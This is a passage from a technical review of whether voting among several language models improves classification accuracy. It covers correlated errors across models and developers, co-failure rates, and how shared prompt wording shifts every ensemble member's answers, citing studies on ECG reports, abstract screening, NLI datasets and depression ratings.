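| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The reported accuracy equals precision at every threshold, which suggests a copying error. The accuracy figures for the ten single models are also impossible, because each exceeds that model's precision. *Order from Chaos* (Kamen, 2025), an earlier study of the same models and texts, contains the same figures. Its abstract gives the models' average recall as 45%, but the figures in its table average 73%. The 45% is how far the highest recall exceeds the lowest.

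These mistakes do not change the F1 scores, which depend only on precision and recall. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same 8,660 texts they used for the final score, but this matters little. They tuned a single number on a large sample, and even the worst threshold gave an F1 of 0.58, above the best single model. A bigger problem is that only the ensemble had a filter fitted to the experts' labelling habits.

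The ensemble also agreed surprisingly closely with the experts. At a threshold of 0.50 it found practically all of their roughly 35,000 labels, and at 0.75 practically every label it returned was one of theirs. Independent human annotators rarely agree that well, even on simpler tasks. One possible explanation is that the experts' labels were not fully independent of the models' output, although Kamen describes the labelling as manual.

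### Hallucinations that a lookup would remove

In both papers, a hallucination is a label outside the taxonomy, the simplest of the three faults called hallucination. Kamen reports that before any voting, the rate ranged from 0.7% of labels for GPT OSS-120B to 5.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. Checking each label against the taxonomy removed all the hallucinated labels but improved the scores only slightly.

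The models' main error was choosing too many valid categories. The experts gave each text 4.01 labels on average, while Claude 3.5 gave 6.32 (6.25 after the check) and Llama 3.3 70B gave 10.51 (9.91 after the check).

Kamen and Kamen write that the ensemble eliminates hallucinations, but they report no hallucination rate for it, before or after voting. Their definition allows the ensemble to return only categories from the taxonomy, so its rate must be zero.

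The rise in F1 comes largely from removing surplus labels. Claude 3.5 had a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.46, while the ensemble had a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.94. Models tend to agree on the central categories and differ on the doubtful ones, so voting removes many of the doubtful ones. Much of this gain would disappear in long-context classification, where a classifier must return exactly one label and so cannot add surplus ones. The study also does not test two cheaper ways to remove surplus labels: asking one model for only its best few categories, and running one model ten times with the same threshold.

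### Seven votes on heart reports

*Large Language Models Powered Multiagent Ensemble for Mitigating Hallucination* (Huang, Nezafati and colleagues, 2024) came closer to counting hallucinated verdicts. Seven open models, which are now old, read a cardiologist's short report on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They answered yes, no or uncertain to whether the report stated that the patient had atrial fibrillation or flutter, two related rhythm disorders.

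The researchers looked for hallucinations in the models' answers on 200 reports, which they also used to refine the prompt. They found 47 in 1,400 answers and classified each by its most serious fault:

- 17 confused degrees of certainty, such as "probable" and "possible".
- 16 invented a fact.
- 10 misunderstood a term or concept.
- 4 contradicted themselves.

Three small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, together produced 30 of the 47 hallucinations. Two models, Gemma 7B and Beluga 70B, produced 12 of the 16 invented facts. Voting should work well against errors concentrated in so few models, but Huang and colleagues did not count how many hallucinations remained after the vote. Their claim of a reduction rests on accuracy scores and one worked example.

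In that example, Gemma wrongly asserted that a report contained the phrase "possible atrial fibrillation/flutter", which appeared in the prompt as a sample of what an uncertain report might say. Two other models drew a false conclusion from the same report, and the correct label won by four votes to three. The researchers call the chance of several models independently producing the same hallucination "vanishingly small". But models can reach the same wrong label for different reasons, and here the correct label would have lost its majority with one more mistake.

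On 600 other reports, the vote was right 98.0% of the time and its best member, Qwen2 72B, was right 97.8% of the time, a difference of one report. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 86.7%. Requiring at least four votes for a label raised the vote's score to 98.2%, but only because the system referred one report to a person and left it out of the score.

The same seven models also classified the social history in patients' notes, where the results give a better reason to use an ensemble:

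| Task | Gemma 7B | Qwen2 72B | Best single member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm | 92.5% | 97.8% | 97.8% (Qwen2 72B) | 98.0% |
| Employment | 67.6% | 92.7% | 93.0% (Qwen 72B) | 95.0% |
| Housing | 99.8% | 93.4% | 99.8% (Gemma 7B) | 99.7% |

Gemma was the worst member on the first two tasks and the best on the third. A user who chose Qwen2 for its result on heart reports and then used it on housing would have scored more than six points below the vote. Voting gained little over the best member, except on employment, but it protected against picking the wrong one.

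### Voting, debate and adjudication on abstracts

Before writing a systematic review, medical researchers read thousands of titles and abstracts to find the relevant studies. *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) compared three ways of combining models for this task, using the same 66,622 records from 28 reviews.

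The researchers turned each review's inclusion criteria into questions. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku answered every question about every abstract and gave reasons. An older language model, BART, then scored how positive each answer was, and the sum of these scores determined the abstract's place in a ranking. The three methods work as follows:

- Voting averages the three models' scores. The paper calls this majority voting, although no model casts a yes-or-no vote.
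- Debate shows each model the others' answers and reasons and lets it revise its own. The ranking then uses one model's revised answers.
- Adjudication gives all the answers to a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. It either answers the question itself, as a judge, or grades the three answers so that better ones count for more.

The work-saved scores below are the share of records a person could leave unread and still find 95% of the relevant studies, minus the 5% they could skip if the records were in random order. Costs are for all 28 reviews.

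| Method | 20 reviews of treatments | 8 reviews of diagnostic tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash alone | 0.481 | 0.529 | $13 |
| Average of three models | 0.606 | 0.680 | $111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash after debate | 0.509 | 0.573 | $139 |
| Claude 3 Haiku after debate | 0.599 | 0.540 | $224 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.517 | 0.550 | $1,613 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as grader | 0.525 | 0.593 | $1,613 |

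Simple averaging saved the most work in both groups and cost about a fourteenth as much as adjudication. It beat Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best single model on this measure, by 12 to 15 points, the clearest gain over an ensemble's best member in any of the studies on short texts. However, it cost eight times as much as running Gemini once, and Akinseloyin and colleagues did not test spending the same money on several runs of Gemini.

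Debate helped the weakest model most. Claude 3 Haiku's score on treatment reviews rose from 0.430 to 0.599, while GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.464 to 0.449. After debate, Haiku's rankings resembled the other models' original rankings more than its own. Debate made the models more alike, and averaging their revised answers saved less work than averaging their original ones, most clearly on diagnostic tests (0.579 compared with 0.680). A layered pipeline can lose independent information in the same way.

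The researchers suggest that the adjudicator, Gemini 1.5 Pro, may favour its own model family. On treatment reviews, it picked Gemini 1.5 Flash as the best of the three models in 45% of cases and GPT-4o mini in only 14%, although the two performed about equally well.

These results are for ranking and might not hold for labels. Averaged scores can separate two abstracts that would get the same yes-or-no votes, so a majority vote would lose some of the advantage. The researchers also did not check whether the abstracts supported the reasons the models gave, so the study does not measure hallucination.

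### Pooling 40 answers from several models

Till and colleagues (October 2025) tested many more combinations, using 15 models and 11 sets of questions on subjects such as school mathematics, virology and common misconceptions. For each combination, they pooled 40 answers per question, used a program to group equivalent answers, and chose the answer given most often.

The spread of the answers also serves as a warning. If a share *P*ᵢ of the answers falls into group *i*, the entropy is

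entropy = −Σ *P*ᵢ ln *P*ᵢ

Entropy is 0 when all 40 answers agree and rises as they diverge. If one model gives the same wrong answer 40 times, the entropy is 0 and gives no sign of the error. If it gives that answer 20 times and a second model gives a different one 20 times, the vote is tied, but the entropy is 0.69, so a user can treat the result as doubtful.

The table compares each team with its best member, which also gave 40 answers. Teams are "strong" if they averaged at least 70% on a separate set of questions, and "well-matched" if their members' scores on those questions had a standard deviation of at most 5 points. Detection means using entropy to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

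| Teams | Beat best member on accuracy | Average change | Beat best member on detection | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and well matched (586) | 92% | +1.33% | 92% | +1.84% |
| Strong (1,580) | 95% | +1.43% | 81% | +1.17% |
| Well matched (928) | 90% | +1.24% | 68% | +0.87% |
| Chosen at random (1,000) | 66% | +0.22% | 8% | −4.03% |

Good teams gained a little accuracy fairly reliably, but random teams gained almost none and were usually worse at detecting errors. Weak members often disagree with correct answers, so high entropy no longer identifies wrong answers. The percentages also make the evidence look more independent than it is, because all the teams are made from the same 15 models and answer the same questions.

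Till and colleagues take higher accuracy as a sign of fewer hallucinations, but a hallucination in their test is a false answer from memory. Models trained on different data may have different gaps in their knowledge, so a vote could correct some of these answers. A model classifying a novel is given the text, and its errors come from overlooking or misreading evidence, so models that make up for gaps in one another's knowledge may not correct one another's reading errors.

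Cost is also an obstacle, since 40 readings of a 100,000-token novel would require 4 million tokens of input for one label. Still, 40 answers from a team can cost less than 40 from its strongest member, because some of the other members have lower prices.

### A vote that lost to its best member

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (October 2025) found no such gain. Its benchmark, AuthenHallu, contains 800 answers that chatbots gave to real users in 2023. Human annotators judged that 251 contained a hallucination. The researchers tested how well six open models could identify those answers, and combined some of the models' judgments by majority vote.

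The best single model, Qwen3-32B, had an F1 of 63.91%. The three votes scored 62.74%, 61.19% and 58.94%. The published precision and recall imply the following counts:

| | Hallucinations found, of 251 | False alarms, of 549 other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 162 | 94 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 181 | 155 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 123 | 103 |
| Vote of these three | 165 | 110 |
| Vote of five models | 145 | 96 |

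The three-member vote found three more hallucinations than Qwen3-32B but raised 16 more false alarms. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to correlated errors, and the counts support this. If the three models had erred independently within each class, the vote would have found about 170 hallucinations and raised about 63 false alarms, much better than its best member. Some of the shared false alarms could be hallucinations that the annotators missed, since the annotators agreed only moderately (0.591, where 1 is perfect agreement).

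The five-member vote did worse because three of its members each found fewer than half of the hallucinations, the same problem the older ensemble had in LongNovel.

In a second test, the models sorted the 251 hallucinations by type. The votes' F1 scores for answers that contradicted earlier context were 0%, 7.69% and 8.00%. This type is the closest to a long-document error, because finding it requires comparing separate parts of a text. Only nine answers were of this type, too few to establish how well any method identifies it. One vote has the same four published scores as Llama 3.1 8B alone, which may be another copying error.

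AuthenHallu's texts are short, averaging 20 tokens per question and 134 per answer. Even so, F1 scores fell for five of the six models when they also saw the previous question and answer. Only Qwen3-32B improved, from 63.91% to 64.27%.

### Conditions that long documents may not meet

Ensembles did best on short texts when their members were about equally good. Nine of Kamen and Kamen's ten models had F1 scores between 0.47 and 0.55, and Till and colleagues' strong ensembles were unlikely to include a very weak member. Longer texts can make the members less evenly matched, as happened in LongNovel's newer ensemble. An ensemble that is well matched on short texts may therefore have one member that is much better than the rest on long ones.

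The number of possible labels matters even more. When there are many, as in Steenhuis's system for legal questions, wrong votes are spread across them. Suppose nine members are each right on only 40% of texts and err independently. With two labels, the majority is right 27% of the time. With hundreds of labels, if no two members choose the same wrong one, the correct label wins whenever at least two members choose it, which happens 93% of the time. Real errors overlap more than that, but the spread of wrong votes explains why voting can work so well with 698 categories.

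None of these studies tested a label that depends on a few sentences far apart in a long text. On a short report or abstract, most competent members will at least pick up the decisive words. In a novel, perhaps only one member will detect that a later chapter contradicts the summary. Till and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a similar weakness on specialized subjects, where models that give the same wrong answer can outvote the only one that is right.

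## How often different models make the same mistake

On LongNovel, voting among the three newer models achieved only about a quarter of the gain that would have been possible if their errors were independent. In larger studies of short texts, models from different developers also tend to be wrong about the same items, and they often give the same wrong answer. Wrong reference labels account for some of this overlap. Researchers disagree about how much shared errors matter compared with the accuracy of the individual models.

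### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on three datasets in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Two of the datasets consist of multiple-choice exam questions from public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other (Helm) by Stanford University. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. They left out questions that either model got right so that two accurate models wouldn't look alike merely because both are usually right.

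| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Answer options | Mostly 10 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if both picked at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |

The random baseline of 33% is too low because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose 70% of the models that miss a question choose one wrong option, 20% another and 10% the third. Two models that err independently would agree 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Tempting options may therefore explain more of the Helm figure of 60% than any similarity between the models does.

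Some pairs are too similar for that explanation. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. An ensemble with both models would in effect count one of them twice.

More accurate models agreed more often when wrong. On Helm, the estimated rate of agreement is 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies and 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation above average. The corresponding figures for Hugging Face are 40% and 45%.

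How often models choose the same wrong label matters most when there are many possible labels, as in Steenhuis's system for legal questions. If an ensemble's members tend to choose the same wrong label, it loses some of the benefit of having wrong votes spread across several labels. With only two labels, the relevant measure is how often the models are wrong about the same document.

### Rating résumés

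The third dataset is closer to document classification. Twenty models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves, using the same criteria. They subtracted their ratings from each model's and checked whether the differences were correlated between models.

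The correlation between the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies was about 0.65. If one model was more generous to an applicant than the human rater, the other usually was too. For two models one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimated correlation rose to 0.74.

However, the method produces some correlation even if the models' errors are unrelated. Every model's difference is calculated from the same human rating, so if the human was too harsh on one applicant, all the models look too generous. If human and model ratings are equally noisy and all their errors are independent, half of the variance in each difference comes from the human, and any two models' differences have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation is higher for more accurate models, because the human's error accounts for a larger share of each difference.

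The models' ratings also correlated with one another about as strongly as with the human ratings. The average correlation between models from different companies was 0.64, and the seven Amazon and Mistral models' correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.46 to 0.73. If the models had shared a large error that the humans did not, their ratings should have correlated much more strongly with one another than with the human ratings. The true correlation between the models' errors is therefore probably well below 0.65. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that judgments of fit are subjective.

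The models' similarity still had practical effects in a simulated job market. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random and each interviewed the top quarter, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms ranked applicants with randomly chosen models instead, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor fits for the job, but the result also shows that a second or third model rarely reversed a rejection.

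### Nine models and 3,000 sentence-level items

Kohli (May 2026) gives the most detailed account of how shared errors affect a vote. In the study, nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations for an event. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the study counts their most common label as correct.

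| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The vote was 6.5 points worse than the best model on SNLI and 2.5 points worse on AlphaNLI. Kohli picked the best model using the same items as the comparison, which slightly favours that model. With 1,000 items, though, luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 6.5 points. On MNLI, removing any one of six models would have made the vote more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro would have helped most, adding 1.3 points.

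All nine models were right on 290 MNLI items and wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. On 29 of the 51, they unanimously chose the same wrong label. Of the 319 unanimous votes, 90.9% were right, compared with 63.1% of votes where at least one model disagreed. Unanimity is therefore a useful sign that a label is right, but accepting every unanimous label unchecked would still mean an error rate of about 9%.

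The models also shared a bias toward the label "contradiction". The panel wrongly chose it in 26 of the 51 universal failures, although it is the correct label for only 16.5% of the items. Voting cannot correct a bias that most of the models have. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature for all nine models left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94.

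### Does it help to mix developers?

People often choose models from different developers to try to get independent errors. Gorbett and colleagues (November 2026) tested this approach with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged whether short claims were true. To compare families, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe compares that activity with the averages for true and false claims, while a logistic probe learns its own weights.

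The table sets these results beside those of the other studies. For Kim and colleagues, the figures are estimates for models of average accuracy.

| Study and data | What it measures | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 0.62 | 0.60 |
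| Kim and colleagues, résumés | Correlation of differences from human rating | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Kohli, MNLI | Error correlation | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | Error correlation | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | Error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |

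Models from different developers shared fewer errors in every row, but the difference was never much more than 0.10, and on the résumés it was not statistically significant. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a base architecture raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 0.076, slightly more than sharing a developer did. This matters for open models because many companies release modified versions of the same original model.

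Whether two models share a developer is also a poor guide to how correlated their errors are. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60, while Gemini's correlation with Meta's Llama 4 Scout was only 0.16. Keeping only the best model from each family cut the panel from nine members to seven and lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

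Mixing families did even less to reduce false agreement, in which two models accept the same false claim. With mass-mean probes, the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With logistic probes, it was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Given the models' individual error rates, about half of all false agreement would have occurred even if their errors were independent. When Gorbett and colleagues included only families with more than one model, mixing families cut the part due to correlation from 4.9 to 3.8 percentage points with mass-mean probes, but the part due to individual error rates rose from 4.9 to 5.1. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a specific pair is far more informative than checking who made the models.

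These family results may not hold exactly for written labels, because probes are trained on labelled examples and were more accurate than the models' written answers. After the researchers adjusted the written answers so that "true" was as common as in the mass-mean probes' outputs, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes. The error correlations were similar, at 0.25 and 0.28.

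### Finding shared errors without labels

The opposite-claims check described earlier counts the cases in which two models accept both a claim and its opposite. It detects some shared errors but misses others.

On the models' unadjusted written answers, the check exposed 71% to 98% of false agreements, depending on the dataset, but mainly because the models answered "yes" too often. After Gorbett and colleagues removed that bias, the range fell to 30% to 78%. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were then false, and the check could prove only 2 to 11 percentage points of that error rate. With probes trained on both versions of each claim, the check exposed as little as 5% of false agreements on one dataset, because such probes rarely give contradictory answers even when they are wrong.

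A user could apply the check to a novel by asking each model, in separate runs, whether a summary is faithful and whether it contains an error. If two models answer "yes" to both questions, they share a mistake. The check might detect a model that approves almost any statement. It would not detect that two models had missed the decisive passage, since each would consistently answer that the summary is faithful and contains no error. It also doubles the number of times each model must process the novel.

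### Why few labels make universal failure rare

Chen (June 2026) tested 67 models on open mathematics questions and found a co-failure rate of 5.2%. The predicted rate was 2.1% when calculated from the average correlation between pairs of models, and 2.3% when calculated from each pair's own correlation. The measured rate is based on only 17 questions, too few for a precise comparison.

When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, they never all got the same question wrong. Chen then removed the answer options and gave questions from the same set to 18 models. All 18 failed 10 (12.7%) of the 79 questions that had a full set of graded answers. Five language models graded the answers by majority vote. The rate falls to 3.8% if an answer counts as correct when any one grader accepts it, and rises to 24.1% if all five must accept it.

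The difference is probably mainly due to the multiple-choice format, which lets models be right by luck. If no model could solve a four-option question and each guessed independently, all 18 would be wrong only 0.6% of the time (0.75¹⁸). The second test also used fewer models, which makes it more likely that all of them fail, but this probably matters less.

When nine models guess independently between two labels, all nine are wrong (a co-failure) only once in 512 times, but the majority is wrong half the time. If a document is misleading, so that each independent model has only a 30% chance of labelling it correctly, at least one of the nine will be right 96% of the time, but the majority will be right only 10% of the time. For a task with two labels, such as "faithful" and "unfaithful", you can therefore infer very little about the vote's accuracy from a low co-failure rate.

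On the multiple-choice science questions, the best single model scored 84.6%, while a perfect rule for choosing a model on each question would have scored 100%. Such a rule is hard to find. Chen tried four automated ways of choosing among 15 models on a different set of questions, and they captured almost none of the possible gain. In one, GPT-5-mini was given each question and a description of every model's strengths, and it always chose the single model that was best overall.

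All the models can also be wrong on the same item when there are only a few labels. Kohli's nine models all failed on 5.1% of MNLI items, which have only three possible labels. That is almost the same rate as in Chen's open mathematics questions. If all nine had guessed at random, they would all have been wrong on only 2.6% of items. Something must have drawn them towards the wrong labels, and one likely cause is their tendency to choose the contradiction label.

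### Correlation, accuracy or universal failure

Researchers disagree about what limits an ensemble. Kohli blames correlated errors. Gorbett and colleagues find that individual accuracy matters about as much as correlation. Chen argues that the co-failure rate sets the limit, and that it cannot be determined from pairwise correlations.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the three are applied to the same data. On MNLI, Kohli's vote was wrong on 28.0% of items. All nine models were wrong on 5.1%, which is less than a fifth of the vote's errors. On the other 22.9%, at least one model had the right label but was outvoted. If the models had been just as accurate but had made their errors independently, the vote would have been wrong on only 6% of items, so correlation explains most of the remaining errors.

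Universal failure mattered more on Chen's mathematics questions. The best single model was wrong on 16.4% of them, and on about a third of those every other model was wrong too. No way of choosing among the models' answers could correct that third, but at least one other model answered each of the rest correctly. The co-failure rate limits how accurate such a choice can be, and a plain majority vote usually falls well short of that limit.

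The most accurate models tend to have the most correlated errors. Weaker models are not necessarily a better choice, because their higher error rate can outweigh their lower correlation, as in the earlier example of false agreement. Similarly, in the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best applicants when each used a developer's latest model, even though those models were more alike than a random selection.

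Error correlation is useful for choosing models once the candidates are about equally accurate. Chen first tested votes by all 455 three-model combinations of 15 models of mixed quality. On average, the vote was 2 points worse than its best member on the easier questions and 10 points worse on the harder ones. But among six models with similar accuracy, a vote by three different models beat a vote by three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between repeated answers.

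Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a different task, in which 15 small and medium-sized open models gave rough numerical estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each model. Yet none of the 4,928 mixtures they tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model.

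Voting can add little even when models are similarly accurate. Kohli's nine models had fairly close error rates on MNLI, between 28% and 36%, but their vote beat the best of them by only 0.2 points.

### Could wrong reference labels explain the overlap?

If a reference label is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer, and this will be counted as a shared error. Even a few wrong labels can therefore make accurate models seem to share many of their errors. Suppose 5% of the reference labels in a four-option test are wrong, and the models' real errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are actually right 90% of the time would appear to make the same mistake on 78% of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two models that are right half the time, the figure would be only 35%. Wrong labels could therefore produce both the high agreement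 that Kim and colleagues found and its rise with accuracy.

Such labels are common enough to be a concern:

- Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, looked at 37 models on MMLU-Pro, the exam that the Hugging Face leaderboard uses. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. Six of those questions had a faulty answer key or more than one correct option.
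- Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for questions that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong label. However, GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong by weighing the judgments of several strong models, so a mistake shared by those models could also pass for a wrong label.
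- *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that frontier models gained ten points through successive corrections of the test labels, while older systems gained barely one in a step that isolated a single correction. The better a model is, the larger the share of its apparent errors that are really errors in the test.

Wrong labels are nevertheless unlikely to be the main cause of the overlap. The 100 annotations in Kohli's data show which items are ambiguous. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. That corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.30, compared with 0.39 for all items.

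Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100 annotations for each item. These panels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, or an average correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. This correlation comes from ambiguity alone, and it was at most half of what the models showed on the same dataset. Because Kohli drew the labels independently for each item, the simulation leaves out any habits that particular people share, so it doesn't prove that real people judge more independently than models do.

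Ambiguity matters more when every model is wrong. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, 36 were in the third of items with the most annotator disagreement and 5 were in the third with the least. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the label counted as correct. Many of these cases are better described as disagreements about meaning than as mistakes by the models.

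Two other studies support the view that bad labels are a minor cause of shared mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič identified 5.5% of their reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, the correlation between models' errors was higher on simple factual statements with almost no labelling mistakes (0.28 for written answers) than on the dataset with the least reliable labels (0.24).

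Models produced some of LongNovel's labels, which can distort the measurement in the opposite direction by hiding errors that the labelling model shares with the models being tested. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model to grade others. It overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. LongNovel's results may therefore understate how often models in an ensemble make the same mistake.

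### From short items to long documents

All of these studies used short items. In MNLI and SNLI, a model reads two sentences. In Gorbett and colleagues' five datasets, the median claim length ranges from 11 to 187 tokens. The résumés are real documents, but far shorter than a novel or a court file.

The errors also differ partly in kind. A model can fail an exam question because it never learned a fact, but a model that reads a novel is given all the evidence and may overlook or misread it. The tasks with sentence pairs and résumés are closer to reading a novel than the exams are, but they do not require a model to find one decisive sentence among thousands.

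The tendencies that models share are the finding most likely to carry over to long documents, because they concern how models use a label, not how much text they read. If most models call two sentences contradictory too often, they may also reject summaries for harmless differences in wording. The older DeepSeek models in LongNovel had the opposite tendency and approved too much, and a vote between them and Claude still did so. Choosing models from different developers does little to make errors independent on short documents, so it is also unlikely to guarantee independent errors on long ones.

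The size of the correlation is much less certain to carry over. On MNLI, Kohli's vote achieved about 1% of the gain over the best model that it would have achieved if the models' errors were independent. LongNovel's newer trio achieved about a quarter. The tasks and ensembles are too different for a close comparison, but these figures don't suggest that long texts make models' errors more correlated.

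Measuring the correlation directly would not require a very large dataset. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes settled after about 200 to 300 items, while LongNovel has 100 summaries at each of its two longest lengths. Co-failure is harder to measure because it is rarer. Chen found no case where every model failed in 130 science questions, but could only conclude that the true rate was probably below 3%.

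## Errors caused by a shared prompt or a shared document

The members of an ensemble usually receive the same instructions and always judge the same document. If either one leads them all to the same wrong label, they make the same error even if their training was very different. Users can avoid some of these errors by changing the prompt, whereas they cannot change what a model learned in training.

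### Why a vote keeps a common shift

Suppose three members read an interview and score the person's depressive symptoms from 0 to 24. A member answers "yes" (depressed) if its score is 10 or more. This interview supports a score of 8, so the right answer is "no". Each member's score varies around 8 with a standard deviation of 2, independently of the others. A single member then wrongly answers "yes" 16% of the time, but a majority of the three does so only 7% of the time.

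Now suppose the user adds an instruction to count indirect signs of depression, and this lowers every member's threshold from 10 to 7. Each member is then wrong 69% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 77% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is wrong 89% of the time. Voting still reduces random variation, but the new wording has made each member more likely to return the wrong label than the right one, so a larger vote returns the wrong label more often.

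The same wording would help identify people whose interviews support a score of 10 or 11, because members with the stricter threshold often miss them. Overall accuracy may hardly change, since the ensemble would miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms. The models can also cause a shared shift, as with the leniency of the two DeepSeek models in LongNovel or a general tendency not to mark outputs invalid.

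### How much the wording and answer format matter

Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, measured such shifts on 189 interviews from DAIC-WOZ, the collection on which Tang and colleagues tested Stacked Multi-Model Reasoning with one shared interview prompt. Eleven open models with 1 to 21 billion parameters filled in the PHQ-8 questionnaire on each person's behalf. Lin varied several choices:

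- Five wordings told the model to complete the questionnaire from the interview, rate as a psychiatrist, count only symptoms the person explicitly reported, answer as the person, or use every cue, including tone and avoidance.
- The model answered with digits, with letters from A for "not at all" to D for "nearly every day", or with the same letters reversed.
- It read either the whole conversation or only the participant's side.

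Including the different ways of turning answers into a score, this made 880 combinations, which Lin calls raters. No participant received the same verdict from all 880. Even among raters that ranked people by severity reasonably well, two chosen at random gave different verdicts for 40% of participants.

Telling the models to count only explicitly reported symptoms lowered the share of people they classified as depressed by a median of 27 percentage points, and the share fell for 10 of the 11 models. Reversing the letters, which has no clinical meaning, changed the share by a median of 21 points and by as much as 85.

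Lin then divided the variance of the symptom scores by source, using 330 of the raters:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between models | 30.0% |
| Effects of answer format that differ by model | 15.8% |
| Stable differences between participants | 10.5% |
| Differences in how models score particular participants | 8.1% |
| Effects of wording common to all models | 7.7% |
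| Effects of answer format common to all models | 5.9% |
| Effects of wording that differ by model | 4.2% |
| All other combinations | 17.8% |

The answer format mostly affected each model differently, so mixing models would average out much of its effect. The wording mostly shifted all the models' answers in the same direction, and mixing models cannot remove that shared shift.

Lin also calculated how dependable an averaged score would be. Dependability is the share of its variance that comes from stable differences between participants:

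dependability = variance between participants / (variance between participants + remaining error variance)

The last column below gives the same ratio without the shifts that affect all participants equally. It measures how consistently the scores rank people.

| Scores averaged over | Dependability | Consistency of ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 1 wording, 1 format | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 1 model, 5 wordings, 3 formats | 0.17 | 0.49 |
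| 11 models, 1 wording, 1 format | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 11 models, 5 wordings, 3 formats | 0.55 | 0.85 |

Using eleven models divides the variance between models by eleven, from 6.94 to 0.63. But if all eleven receive the same prompt, the common effects of wording (1.78) and format (1.36) are not reduced, and together they exceed the variance between participants (2.44). Using one model with many prompts leaves the variance between models at 6.94. Mixing models helped more than mixing prompts, and mixing both helped most.

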